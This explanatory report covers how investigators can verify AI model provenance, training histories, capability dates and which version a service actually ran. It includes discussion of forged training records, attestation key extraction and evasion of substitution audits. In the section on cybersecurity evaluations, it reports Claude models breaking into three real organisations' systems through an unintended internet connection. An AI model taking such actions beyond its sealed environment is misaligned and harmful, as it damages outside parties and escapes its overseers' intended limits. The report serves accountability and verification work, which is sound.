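Signatures help only if somebody checks them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automatic gate that a model must pass before an organisation trains it further or deploys it. The developer supplies signed claims about the training, such as the datasets and code, and about the release, such as its file format and the results of security scans. Each claim refers to the model's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different model. The gate checks the evidence, scans the files and allows, quarantines or blocks the model.

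In the paper's hypothetical example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the organisation also has a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious files, it can load the model there and block it if it tries to contact outside servers.

Tan and colleagues have not tested any of this. Their position paper outlines experiments with known attacks, which would also measure delays and false alarms on harmless models. They acknowledge that static checks cannot reliably find a subtle backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare input.

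*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes an existing, narrower tool for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers. The tool, a Sigstore component, checks a model's signature before the model starts, but only where an operator has labelled the workload for it. Even for NVIDIA's signed models, checking the signature on download is still a manual step. An investigator who hears that a company "uses model signing" should therefore ask whether its servers would have blocked an unsigned model.

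### Two attacks

The public learned in December 2020 that attackers had inserted a backdoor into updates from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the attack opened backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. According to SLSA, the attackers had compromised the build platform and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. They did not need a signing key because SolarWinds signed the infected updates itself, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys.

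Basic provenance would probably not have revealed this attack. The platform would have listed the right commit, the right builder, and the hash of the infected file, and every check would have passed. Build Level 3 would have made the attack harder by isolating the builds and protecting the signing key, but it would not have helped once the attackers controlled the part of the platform that writes the provenance.

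A second build on an independent platform could have exposed the attack, because clean source code would have produced a file with a different hash. This works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same inputs always produce exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai cite continuous rebuild tests of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, in which over 96% of packages were reproducible. For closed-source software like SolarWinds's, the company would have to show its code to outsiders or pay for several independent build systems of its own. The rebuilders must also not share a weakness that would let one attacker into all of them.

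The attack on xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, worked differently. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the project's trust and became a maintainer. In February and March 2024 they published two releases with a backdoor that affected remote logins. The release archives contained a build script that was not in the public repository. The script extracted the malicious code from files disguised as test data, which were in the repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins were slow.

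A signature would not have helped, because the attacker was authorized to sign releases. Provenance could have helped if Linux distributors had accepted only archives that an independent platform had built from the public repository. The attacker's hand-made archive would then have lacked acceptable provenance. SLSA makes a similar argument about event-stream, an earlier attack in which the malicious package also differed from its source.

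However, the attacker could have put the script in the repository instead, where provenance would have recorded it as legitimate source. Reviewers would have been more likely to see it there, but they had already missed the disguised test files. A maintainer also controls the build steps and could have made one of them download the script. Source Level 4 would have required a second trusted person to approve each change, which is a real obstacle unless that person is careless or is the attacker under another name.

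### What provenance leaves out about deployment

The platform signs the provenance for version 2.3 when the build ends, before deployment, so even perfect provenance cannot show which users had the release. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file's route from build to user is outside SLSA's scope. A Sigstore signature doesn't show the route either, since a publisher can upload the same signed file to two places.

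Old releases keep their provenance too, so on 3 March the statements for versions 2.2 and 2.3 would both pass every check, regardless of which version was running. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against automatically treating a signed SLSA attestation as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

A record from an admission gate is more direct evidence of what the service was running. It might show that a group of servers accepted version 2.3 at 11:20 on 2 March. The investigator would still need to know whether that version stayed on those servers and whether one of them handled the user's message.

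### The build claim in the invented case

In September the company hands over the release file and its provenance. The file's hash matches the one the provenance lists for its subject, the signature is valid, and the parameters name the repository and tag that the company's release rules required. The investigator then opens the file that the company timestamped on 26 February and finds the same code and weights that the provenance lists as inputs.

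The build claim now holds, provided the build platform recorded the build accurately. If the company runs the platform, the investigator could ask for a second build on an independent machine and compare the hashes. If the weights were missing from the list of inputs, the investigator could extract them from the release and hash them directly. That would not work if the build had quantized the weights, and the investigator would then have to repeat the quantization with the same settings.

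The investigator can now say what is in the file called version 2.3, but has no evidence yet that the file was on the server that answered the user at 14:05.

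## What can training records show about when a capability existed?

Version 2.3 is a trained model, and neither its timestamp nor its build provenance shows what it could do. Suppose the user's message at 14:05 referred to suicide only indirectly, and the company says that by 3 March its classifier could recognise such messages. To test this claim, the investigator has to examine the model itself and perhaps its training records.

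### Three dates

A capability has three dates, which are easy to confuse:

1. when a model first had the capability
2. when the developer measured it
3. when users could use it

In the invented case, training might have ended on 20 January, and the company might have released version 2.3 to users on 2 March and first tested it on indirect messages on 10 March. The company's claim about 3 March could then be true even though nobody there knew it at the time. A careful developer tests for a dangerous capability, such as finding software flaws, before the release.

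Test reports show when a model was tested, and deployment records show when it was released. The date when it first had a capability is harder to establish, partly because capabilities often grow gradually during training. Suppose copies of the classifier saved on 5, 12 and 19 January catch 30%, 55% and 70% of indirect messages, respectively. If "could recognise" means catching half of these messages, the classifier acquired the capability between 5 and 12 January, but if it means catching 60%, the date falls between 12 and 19 January. The company should therefore fix the test and the pass mark before anyone tests the old copies, so that it can't pick the mark that gives the most convenient date.

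### Abilities that come to light later

A model's weights do not change after training, but people may find ways to get better results from them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.9% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The published score is 66.7%. The paper attributes the difference to prompting, since the prompts behind the published score included five worked examples and its own included none. A low score may therefore result from a poor test rather than a weak model.

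Tools can give a language model new capabilities. A model that can run programs and read the error messages will probably find software flaws that it would miss by reading code alone. That capability depends on both the model and the tools, so it could not have existed until both did.

Further training is harder to classify. A few hundred examples may bring out an ability the model nearly had already, while a few million may teach it a new one, and there is no sharp line between the two. Either way, the training produces new weights with a new hash and a later date.

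A useful claim about a capability specifies the weights, the prompt, the tools and any further training. If an investigator in September gets a result from February's weights using a prompt written in June, the weights had the potential in February, but perhaps nobody could have used it then. This distinction matters less for the hypothetical classifier, which reads each message in a fixed format and returns a score.

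### What a training run leaves behind

| Record | What it contains | What it can date |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Code version, settings, random seeds | The plan for the run, but not the run itself |
| Data hashes | Fingerprints of the dataset or of each batch | The latest date by which the data existed |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights at intervals | The model at each stage, which people can still test later |
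| Loss curves | The model's error at each step | Overall progress, but hardly any single capability |
| Hardware logs | Chips in use, power, job times | When the machines were busy, but not what they computed |

A record can show when something existed only if its date is reliable, so most of these records need a trusted timestamp. Tan and colleagues, who proposed the gate for unsigned models, would have developers sign the training run's start and end times, the type of chip, a checksum of the training log and the hashes of the output files. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a more detailed record, a hash-chained ledger with an entry for each training step or checkpoint. Each entry lists the documents in the batch, the test results and a hash-like commitment to the new weights.

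The ledger does not prove that any step was computed correctly. A company could also write the whole chain in one afternoon after the training, unless it had to give the latest hash to an outsider about once a day while the training was running.

Checkpoints are the best evidence of when a capability emerged, because an investigator can still test them, but they take up a lot of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, and 100 copies take up 81 terabytes. A company may well have deleted the copy that would show when the capability emerged.

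### When does a run reach 10²⁵ operations?

Because capabilities are hard to date, some rules use the amount of computation instead. For example, a run of more than 10²⁵ operations can trigger a duty to notify the EU. The usual estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the units of text that the model processes in training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

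Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters starts training on 1 December 2025 and processes half a trillion tokens a day. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the run reaches 10²⁵ operations after 10²⁵ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 23.8 trillion tokens. This takes 47.6 days, which puts the date at day 48, 17 January 2026.

An auditor who wants to rely on this date has to trust several logged quantities:

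- **Parameters.** The auditor can count these in the weights file, but some models use only part of their weights for each token. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active at a time. A model like this would need 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, whereas a careless auditor who counted all the parameters would get 1.7 trillion.
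- **Tokens per day.** This is the batch size times the number of steps, and the final weights do not reveal it. If the true rate was 10% lower, the date moves to day 53.
- **Starting point.** If the run continued from an older model that had already taken 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the rules count those, it passes the mark on day 29.
- **Dates of the steps.** These come from the company's own clock unless somebody else timestamped the log.

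The number of chips used gives a rough check on the training log. The invented run needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If each chip manages 400 trillion, that takes about 6,100 chips, so a cloud provider's bill for 3,000 would show that something in the log was wrong. The bill would be fairly good evidence because the developer did not write it. But it would not show which model the chips were training, and passing 10²⁵ operations does not show that the model had any particular capability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that enforcement of compute thresholds still relies on developers' self-reports.

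### Repeating part of the training

An auditor could check the log by repeating the whole run, but this would cost as much as the original. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only selected parts. They wanted to help developers prove that a stolen model was theirs, but the same record can support other claims about a run. It works like this:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records the settings, the data used in each step and the hashes of those data.
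2. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and can have it timestamped.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They should look like random numbers from the stated distribution, or come from an older model that has a proof of its own.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier selects the intervals in which the weights changed most. A forger who skipped steps would probably have to make large jumps.
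5. The verifier starts from the saved weights *W*ₜ, repeats the *k* steps and compares the result, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ, with the next checkpoint, *W*ₜ₊ₖ. The interval passes if the distance between them is at most a tolerance *δ*.

The tolerance is necessary because the same training step can give slightly different weights each time. Chips add numbers in varying orders, and rounding makes the sums differ. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps and measured how far a repeated run ended up from the original, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. The error was about 0.001 after one repeated step but about 0.97 after the whole run, almost as large as for an unrelated model, even though the data, settings and starting weights were the same. Software settings meant to remove randomness only reduced the error to about 0.58. The verifier therefore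 has to check short intervals, although saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data was often sufficient.

Even a perfect proof of this kind does not show when the training took place. The stages of the run can be dated only if the developer timestamped the checkpoints as it saved them.

### Forged training histories

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as honest training. Later papers, notably *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found ways to do it with less. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe two kinds of attack. In one, the forger picks starting weights that are already close to the final ones but still pass the loose statistical tests for randomness. In the other, the forger slightly distorts the training examples, or reorders them, so that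 each step moves the weights towards the desired result. The tolerance makes forgery easier because the recomputed steps only have to come close to the recorded ones.

A developer could forge a training history to hide where a capability came from. For example, it could train a model on a collection of software exploits, then present a history that omits them. Choi and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the developer cannot choose them to suit a forged history.

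They also found that a model briefly remembers the examples it has just seen. For an example *d* and weights *W*, they define

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*.

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-2 and models of up to a billion parameters, and found that a model's memorization of a training example was highest at the checkpoint right after it had trained on that example. If the examples that a developer lists for an interval show no such peak, the model probably did not train on them then. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The researchers say their methods are not provably robust, and that a check that uses little computation will almost certainly miss a few changed examples. The verifier must also see the developer's data and weights.

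*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that removes the need for a tolerance. The developer computes with more digits than it needs and rounds each intermediate result. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the developer logs which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. The method produced exactly the same weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

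Since a faithful rerun now reproduces the weights exactly, the developer and the auditor can compare hashes. If their final hashes differ, they can use binary search to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. However, the auditor must first repeat the entire run, which few auditors could afford for a large model.

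*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a way to check training records with less computation. The system adds a signed record of every training step to a hash chain and replays a random 1% of the steps during training. If every replay of a false step exposes it, a developer who falsifies 100 steps has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who falsifies 500 has less than a 1% chance. Liu and Sharma report that training took at most 1.19 times as long as normal in their main tests, on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The main weakness is that the practical version relies on a scrambled checking program that runs on the developer's own machines and that the developer supposedly cannot alter.

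### Proofs that keep the model secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. A developer could use one to convince an auditor that a training run gave the claimed result, without showing the data or the weights. However, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proof usually reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

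These proofs take a long time to generate. *zkDL* (2023) was presented as the first such proof for training deep neural networks. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that developers could prove one step of fine-tuning for language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds. That is still about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and this type of fine-tuning adjusts only a small added part of the model. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps on one chip would take about 29 days.

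Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that these systems prove an approximation of the model's computation, because they convert the model to simpler arithmetic than the chips use. They propose a cheaper design for the largest models. The developer would publish hashes of its plan, data, starting weights and intermediate results, and would later have to prove randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but they have not built the system and expect even a prototype to take about 36 months.

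In their design, an auditor-owned device also records hashes of the traffic between the developer's machines. Without this independent record, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps, but its design would normally re-run random samples on isolated machines instead of using zero-knowledge proofs.

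Proving a test result, without proving anything about the training, may be enough to settle a dispute about a capability. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor choose a type of score before the developer publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor chooses the test questions after that, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For the parts of the computation that the researchers measured, a proof took 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The proof time does not depend on the length of the training run.

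If a developer timestamps its commitment to a model's weights in February, an auditor can choose the questions in September and still learn what the model could do in February. The proof uses a rounded copy of the weights, so the score may differ slightly from the original model's.

None of these methods can show that a developer did not have a capability earlier, because the developer may have trained another model and either kept no records or not disclosed them. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre's workload has a property that serving users naturally has and large-scale training cannot have. This might expose a secret training run while it was under way, but would be little help in detecting one that had already finished.

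### Training on hardware that signs

A faster alternative is to train inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can attest to the code it runs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses one that covers both the processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. After a training run, the hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the data, settings, model design and finished model.

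Large datasets are hard to verify because they stay on an ordinary disk, where someone could change them during the run, and because training reads them in random order. An ordinary running hash changes with the order in which records are read. PAL\*M instead hashes each record together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results, which gives the same product in any order.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% extra time for common operations. They tested training on a model with only 124 million parameters, and fine-tuning on models of 3.8 to 8 billion. Hashing from disk can add much more time. Computing statistics on one large set of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. When the data fitted into protected memory, the difference was negligible.

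The verifier has to trust the chip makers, and PAL\*M does not protect against physical tampering with the hardware. This is a weakness if the developer under suspicion owns the building, because it would have physical access to the hardware. The report of the *AViD Workshop 2026* also finds current versions of this hardware generally unsuitable for large-scale training of the biggest models.

A statement about one run can be part of a longer chain. In *Atlas* (2025), each stage from data preparation to deployment produces a signed statement that contains the hashes of the statements for its inputs. This would extend the chain of hashes behind version 2.3 back to its training data.

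### Tying a test result to one model

An ordinary test report contains a model's name and a score, so a company could test one model and release another under the same name. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a trusted execution environment that neither the developer nor the auditor controls:

1. The hardware starts a known program and signs a statement of what it has loaded.
2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
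3. The program runs the test, and neither side sees the other's files.
4. The hardware signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the result goes into a transparency log.

The score is now tied to one model file, and the log gives the latest date on which it could have been measured. In Schnabl and colleagues' example, the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to show that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The operator would also need evidence of which model was driving.

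Their prototype was slow and expensive because it could not use a graphics chip. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much at the paper's prices. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the cost of the protected environment. They expect suitable graphics chips to bring the extra cost down to about five times. They also had to shrink the model to make it fit, and it scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. A signed statement can show that the small model came from the large one, but the 51.4% score applies only to the small model.

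### What could version 2.3 do?

The investigator needs very little of this for 3 March, because the weights from 26 February still exist. The investigator can write 500 indirect messages about suicide, run them through those weights with the original settings, and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 350, the company's claim about the capability is broadly true, although the classifier misses 30% of such messages. The investigator can also run the user's own message.

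The training records would matter if the company claimed an earlier date. If it said that its classifier could already recognise indirect messages on 12 January, for example, it would need a checkpoint from that week with a matching timestamp. A loss curve would not be enough, and a test report from January would help only if it contained the model's hash and somebody outside the company could vouch for the report's date.

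## How can anyone tell whether the released version was the one running?

The investigator knows what version 2.3 contains and roughly what it can do, but not which program checked the user's message at 14:05. After a build, the company decides which users get the release, on which machines and with which settings. It can change any of these choices without altering the release file, so the file's hash, signature and provenance would still pass every check.

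The table below uses three new terms. A *feature switch* turns part of a program on or off without a new release. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a company puts at the start of a conversation. A *developer interface*, or API, lets other companies' programs send requests directly to the model.

| What may differ | How it might have affected the user at 14:05 | What an investigator should ask for |
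|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The company had moved only 60% of its servers to version 2.3 | The release's hash on each server, with times |
| Feature switch | Version 2.3 was on the server, but an engineer had switched it off for new accounts | The switch's history and the accounts it covered |
| Settings | The classifier blocked answers only above a score of 0.95 instead of 0.40 | The settings file and its history |
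| System prompt | The chatbot had instructions to continue after a warning | The full prompt from that conversation |
| Routing | At a busy moment, the message went to a backup model that had no classifier | The router's record of that request |
| Region | Servers in the user's country still ran version 2.2 | The release in use in each region |
| Interface | The user was on another company's app, which reached the model without the classifier | The account and interface behind the request |

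### Knight Capital's eighth server

In July 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital installed new code in the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock market, updating a few of the program's eight servers each day. The US securities regulator, the SEC, found that a technician had missed one server and that nobody had checked the work (*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013).

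The new code reused a switch that had once started an older function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth server, the switch started the old function, which kept trading after filling a customer's order. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight could truthfully have said that morning it had released the new code, but an auditor who checked one server at random would have had a seven in eight chance of finding nothing wrong.

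Trying to undo the release made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven good servers, and the switch then started the old function on those as well. A log entry such as "returned to previous version" would have been accurate, but a reader could not have learned from it what the servers were doing.

Knight also had a useful record of the error before the market opened. One of its systems had sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function, but staff did not generally read such emails. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the losses. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

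### Faults in how Anthropic served its models

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got noticeably worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, corrupted the output of three models from 25 August. The third was an error in a compiler, the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

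All three faults arose in the serving system, so a hash of the weights would probably have matched throughout. Anthropic ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and the same model could work properly on one kind and badly on another. The 16% figure doesn't show whether a particular request was affected. Finding that out would require the router's record of the request.

Anthropic itself needed some time to work out what had been running. On 9 September 2025, *Model output quality*, its public log of the incident, listed two faults and the dates of each. Three days later the company added another model to the second fault, and it published the full explanation on 17 September. A regulator who had asked on 9 September about the service in August would have received an honest but incomplete answer.

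In the spring of 2026 the causes were partly settings and prompts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming tool, Claude Code, perform worse:

- On 4 March it lowered the default effort that the models put into reasoning, and restored it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from idle sessions. Because of a bug, the tool cleared it again at every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
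- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction four days later, after one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

The changes affected different users on different dates, and none affected the developer interface. At first Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints. An internal experiment and an unrelated display change made the second bug harder to find. If a company's staff saw a safeguard working on 3 March, that is therefore weak evidence that it was working for the public, unless the staff were using the same version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

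### xAI's altered prompt

Early on 14 May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball or video games. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made the change at about 3:15 am and bypassed its review process for prompts. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI gave this explanation nearly two days after the change.

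Even this fairly precise statement is ambiguous by an hour. xAI gave the time as 3:15 am "PST", or Pacific Standard Time, which is 11:15 UTC. But California was on daylight time in May, when 3:15 am is 10:15 UTC. xAI probably meant local time, but someone would have to ask the company to settle a dispute over what Grok's prompt was at 10:40 UTC.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. A public history shows which prompt the company published and roughly when. It would not necessarily expose an employee who altered the prompt on the live service and left the published copy alone.

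A published prompt may also apply to only some conversations. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of each current model's core prompt and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to the app's prompts do not apply to the developer interface.

### Safeguards that depend on the interface

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two measures on Claude.ai, the company's own website. System prompts instruct the model to be politically neutral, and a banner directs people who ask about voting to a reliable source. People who use the same model through another company's product may get neither.

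A test through the developer interface may therefore give different answers from a test on the website, even when both use the same model. If the developer interface test found many wrong answers about voting, an investigator could not tell from it whether visitors to Claude.ai had seen the same errors. A record of the system prompt and safeguards behind each answer would help the investigator find out.

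### Test environments that were online

The sealed environments in which developers test dangerous capabilities are also safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The first incident was in April, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the connection until a review in July.

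An investigator who had only the prompts would have concluded that the environment was sealed. The transcripts of what the models did showed that it was not, but someone had to search them to find this out. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

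Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests could have revealed the problem sooner. For example, a program inside the environment could try to reach an outside website at the start of each run and log the result. This simpler check might have prevented the problem, and its log would be much better evidence than a sentence in a prompt.

The models in these tests also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany the released versions. An investigator who knew only a model's name could easily assume those safeguards were on.

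### Remote attestation step by step

In most of these cases, outsiders learned what had been running from the company's own account. Remote attestation gives them evidence from the machine's hardware. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, which even the operator's administrators should be unable to tamper with. For version 2.3 it might work like this:

1. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
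2. A verifier, who might be the user's app or an auditor, sends a random nonce.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a public key that the environment has just created. The chip's manufacturer has certified the signing key, and the operator should have no way to extract it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and makes sure that the chip's own software has no known flaws.
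5. The verifier compares the measurement with the one expected for the published build.
6. If they match, the verifier encrypts the message with the public key from the report, so that only this environment can read it.

Many systems measure several components in turn and combine the hashes in a register:

new value = *H*(old value, hash of the next component),

where *H* is a hash function. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A program that loads later can add to the register but cannot reset it without a restart, so it cannot conceal an altered program that loaded before it.

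As in a timestamp request, the nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old report, in this case one made before an engineer changed the software. The key in the last step prevents anyone from using a machine running the released version to answer the verifier's challenge while another machine handles the users' messages.

The measurement compared in step 5 often covers an operating system and the layout of memory as well as the release, so it usually differs from the hash of the release file. The company therefore has to publish the expected measurement, or enough material for an outsider to compute it. If the source code is secret, the verifier also needs build provenance to link that measurement to particular code.

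A nonce proves freshness only to the person who chose it. To convince an investigator in September, the company could set the nonce to the value that a public randomness beacon published at 14:04, then have the signed report timestamped at 14:06. This would show that the chip signed the report between those two times.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It requires attestation before a device sends any data. Apple puts the measurements of every production release in a transparency log and publishes the software images for outside researchers to examine.

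Before a phone sends a request, it obtains attestations from several servers and compares their measurements with the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match the log can read it. If an Apple engineer installed an unlisted version on a server, phones would not send requests to that server. In the invented case, the same design would have kept the user's message from reaching any server with an unlisted classifier.

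The user still has to place a lot of trust in Apple, which designs the chips, certifies their keys and writes the phone software that does the checking. Apple could also list a release with a flaw that no researcher notices. If the log contained both version 2.2 and version 2.3, either could run unless the phone's software required the newer one.

The system is also better at preventing a substitution than at proving later what happened. Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after they answer a request. Users can export a report of their phone's recent requests, but it covers at most the last seven days, so it is of little use in a dispute that arises later.

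### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement covers only what the hardware hashed, usually when the program loaded. If the program later reads the classifier's weights, blocking threshold or system prompt from disk, someone can change them without changing the measurement. The designer can prevent this by having the measured program hash those files too and include the hashes in the report. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running program may still be able to alter it in memory after the measurement.

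Unattested machines matter too. A router could bypass an attested classifier, or a feature switch on the web server could discard its output. The company could also attest 1,000 servers but handle the user's request on an unattested one, unless the user's app accepts only attested keys.

In the incidents above, attestation would have exposed Knight's eighth server, because its measurement would have differed from those of the other seven. It would have revealed xAI's altered prompt only if the measurement included the prompt. It probably would not have caught Anthropic's compiler error, because the faulty program was the one the company meant to run. In the cyber tests, a correct measurement of the test program would not have revealed an open network connection elsewhere.

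### Physical attacks

In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks on trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. An attacker with physical access to a server places a device between the processor and the memory chips and reads or alters the data passing between them. The researchers used some of these attacks to extract keys that sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key could produce a valid report for version 2.3 while running something else.

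Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. This advice does not help if the company that made the disputed statement owns the building, so a report from an independent cloud provider's machines would be more convincing.

A timestamp limits what someone can forge with an extracted key. Someone who extracts a key in June can forge a report with the beacon value from 3 March, but cannot get an honest authority to stamp it with that date. A report stamped in March would still be open to doubt if the company could have had the key by then.

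### Tests from outside

If a company offers no attestation, outsiders can still send questions to its service and study the answers. Most research on this concerns *model substitution*, in which a provider charges for one language model and runs a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several methods for detecting when a provider has substituted a smaller model or a quantized copy.

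The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked the original and quantized versions of four models 500 times each. The answers gave only the model's family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the questions were about size or quantization, less than 5% of the answers were correct. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama, made by Meta, often made it give a false identity.

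Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart, and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. When Cai and colleagues tried to tell original models from their quantized versions, accuracy was about 49–52%, no better than chance.

A third method compares many answers from the suspect service, *P*, with answers from a trusted copy, *Q*. The test defines the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which they have the same token, and then computes

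difference = average similarity within *P* + average similarity within *Q* − 2 × average similarity between *P* and *Q*.

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger result is due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the result. Cai and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It hardly worked on smaller models, detecting quantization in less than 20% of trials and usually in about 5%, roughly the false alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but became weaker when the provider used the substitute for only some requests.

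A model's token probabilities are stronger evidence of which model is running than the text it produces, but in March 2025 four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not reveal them. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

More recent tests are cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify language models by what they choose when asked to pick something at random. One model might pick the number 7 far more often than another. The tester sends 250 requests, spread over five such questions, and compares the choices with a stored record from a trusted service. The researchers tested all 240 ways of completely substituting one of 16 models for another. They report high detection rates, again with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. They estimated the cost for four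 of the models at between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

This test examines behaviour and does not verify weights, so a changed system prompt or setting can raise an alarm even when the model is the right one. That could help an investigator who wants to know whether anything has changed, but the test alone cannot identify the cause. Miao and colleagues can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, if the provider chooses those requests at random. An estimate of 10%, for example, would not show which model answered a particular user.

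The tests now cover settings too. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit, without a trusted copy for comparison, whether a service delivers the reasoning effort the customer paid for. Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default effort shows why such audits matter even when the model stays the same.

None of these tests was designed for a classifier that runs behind a chatbot and whose scores users never see. An outsider would have to send messages that version 2.3 catches and version 2.2 misses, and see whether the chatbot offers crisis resources.

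### Why a test has to happen at the time

A test in September measures the service as it runs in September, and by then the company may have replaced the classifier, the settings and the servers several times. The company could restart version 2.3 for the investigator, but the investigator would then be testing a system that the company had set up for the test.

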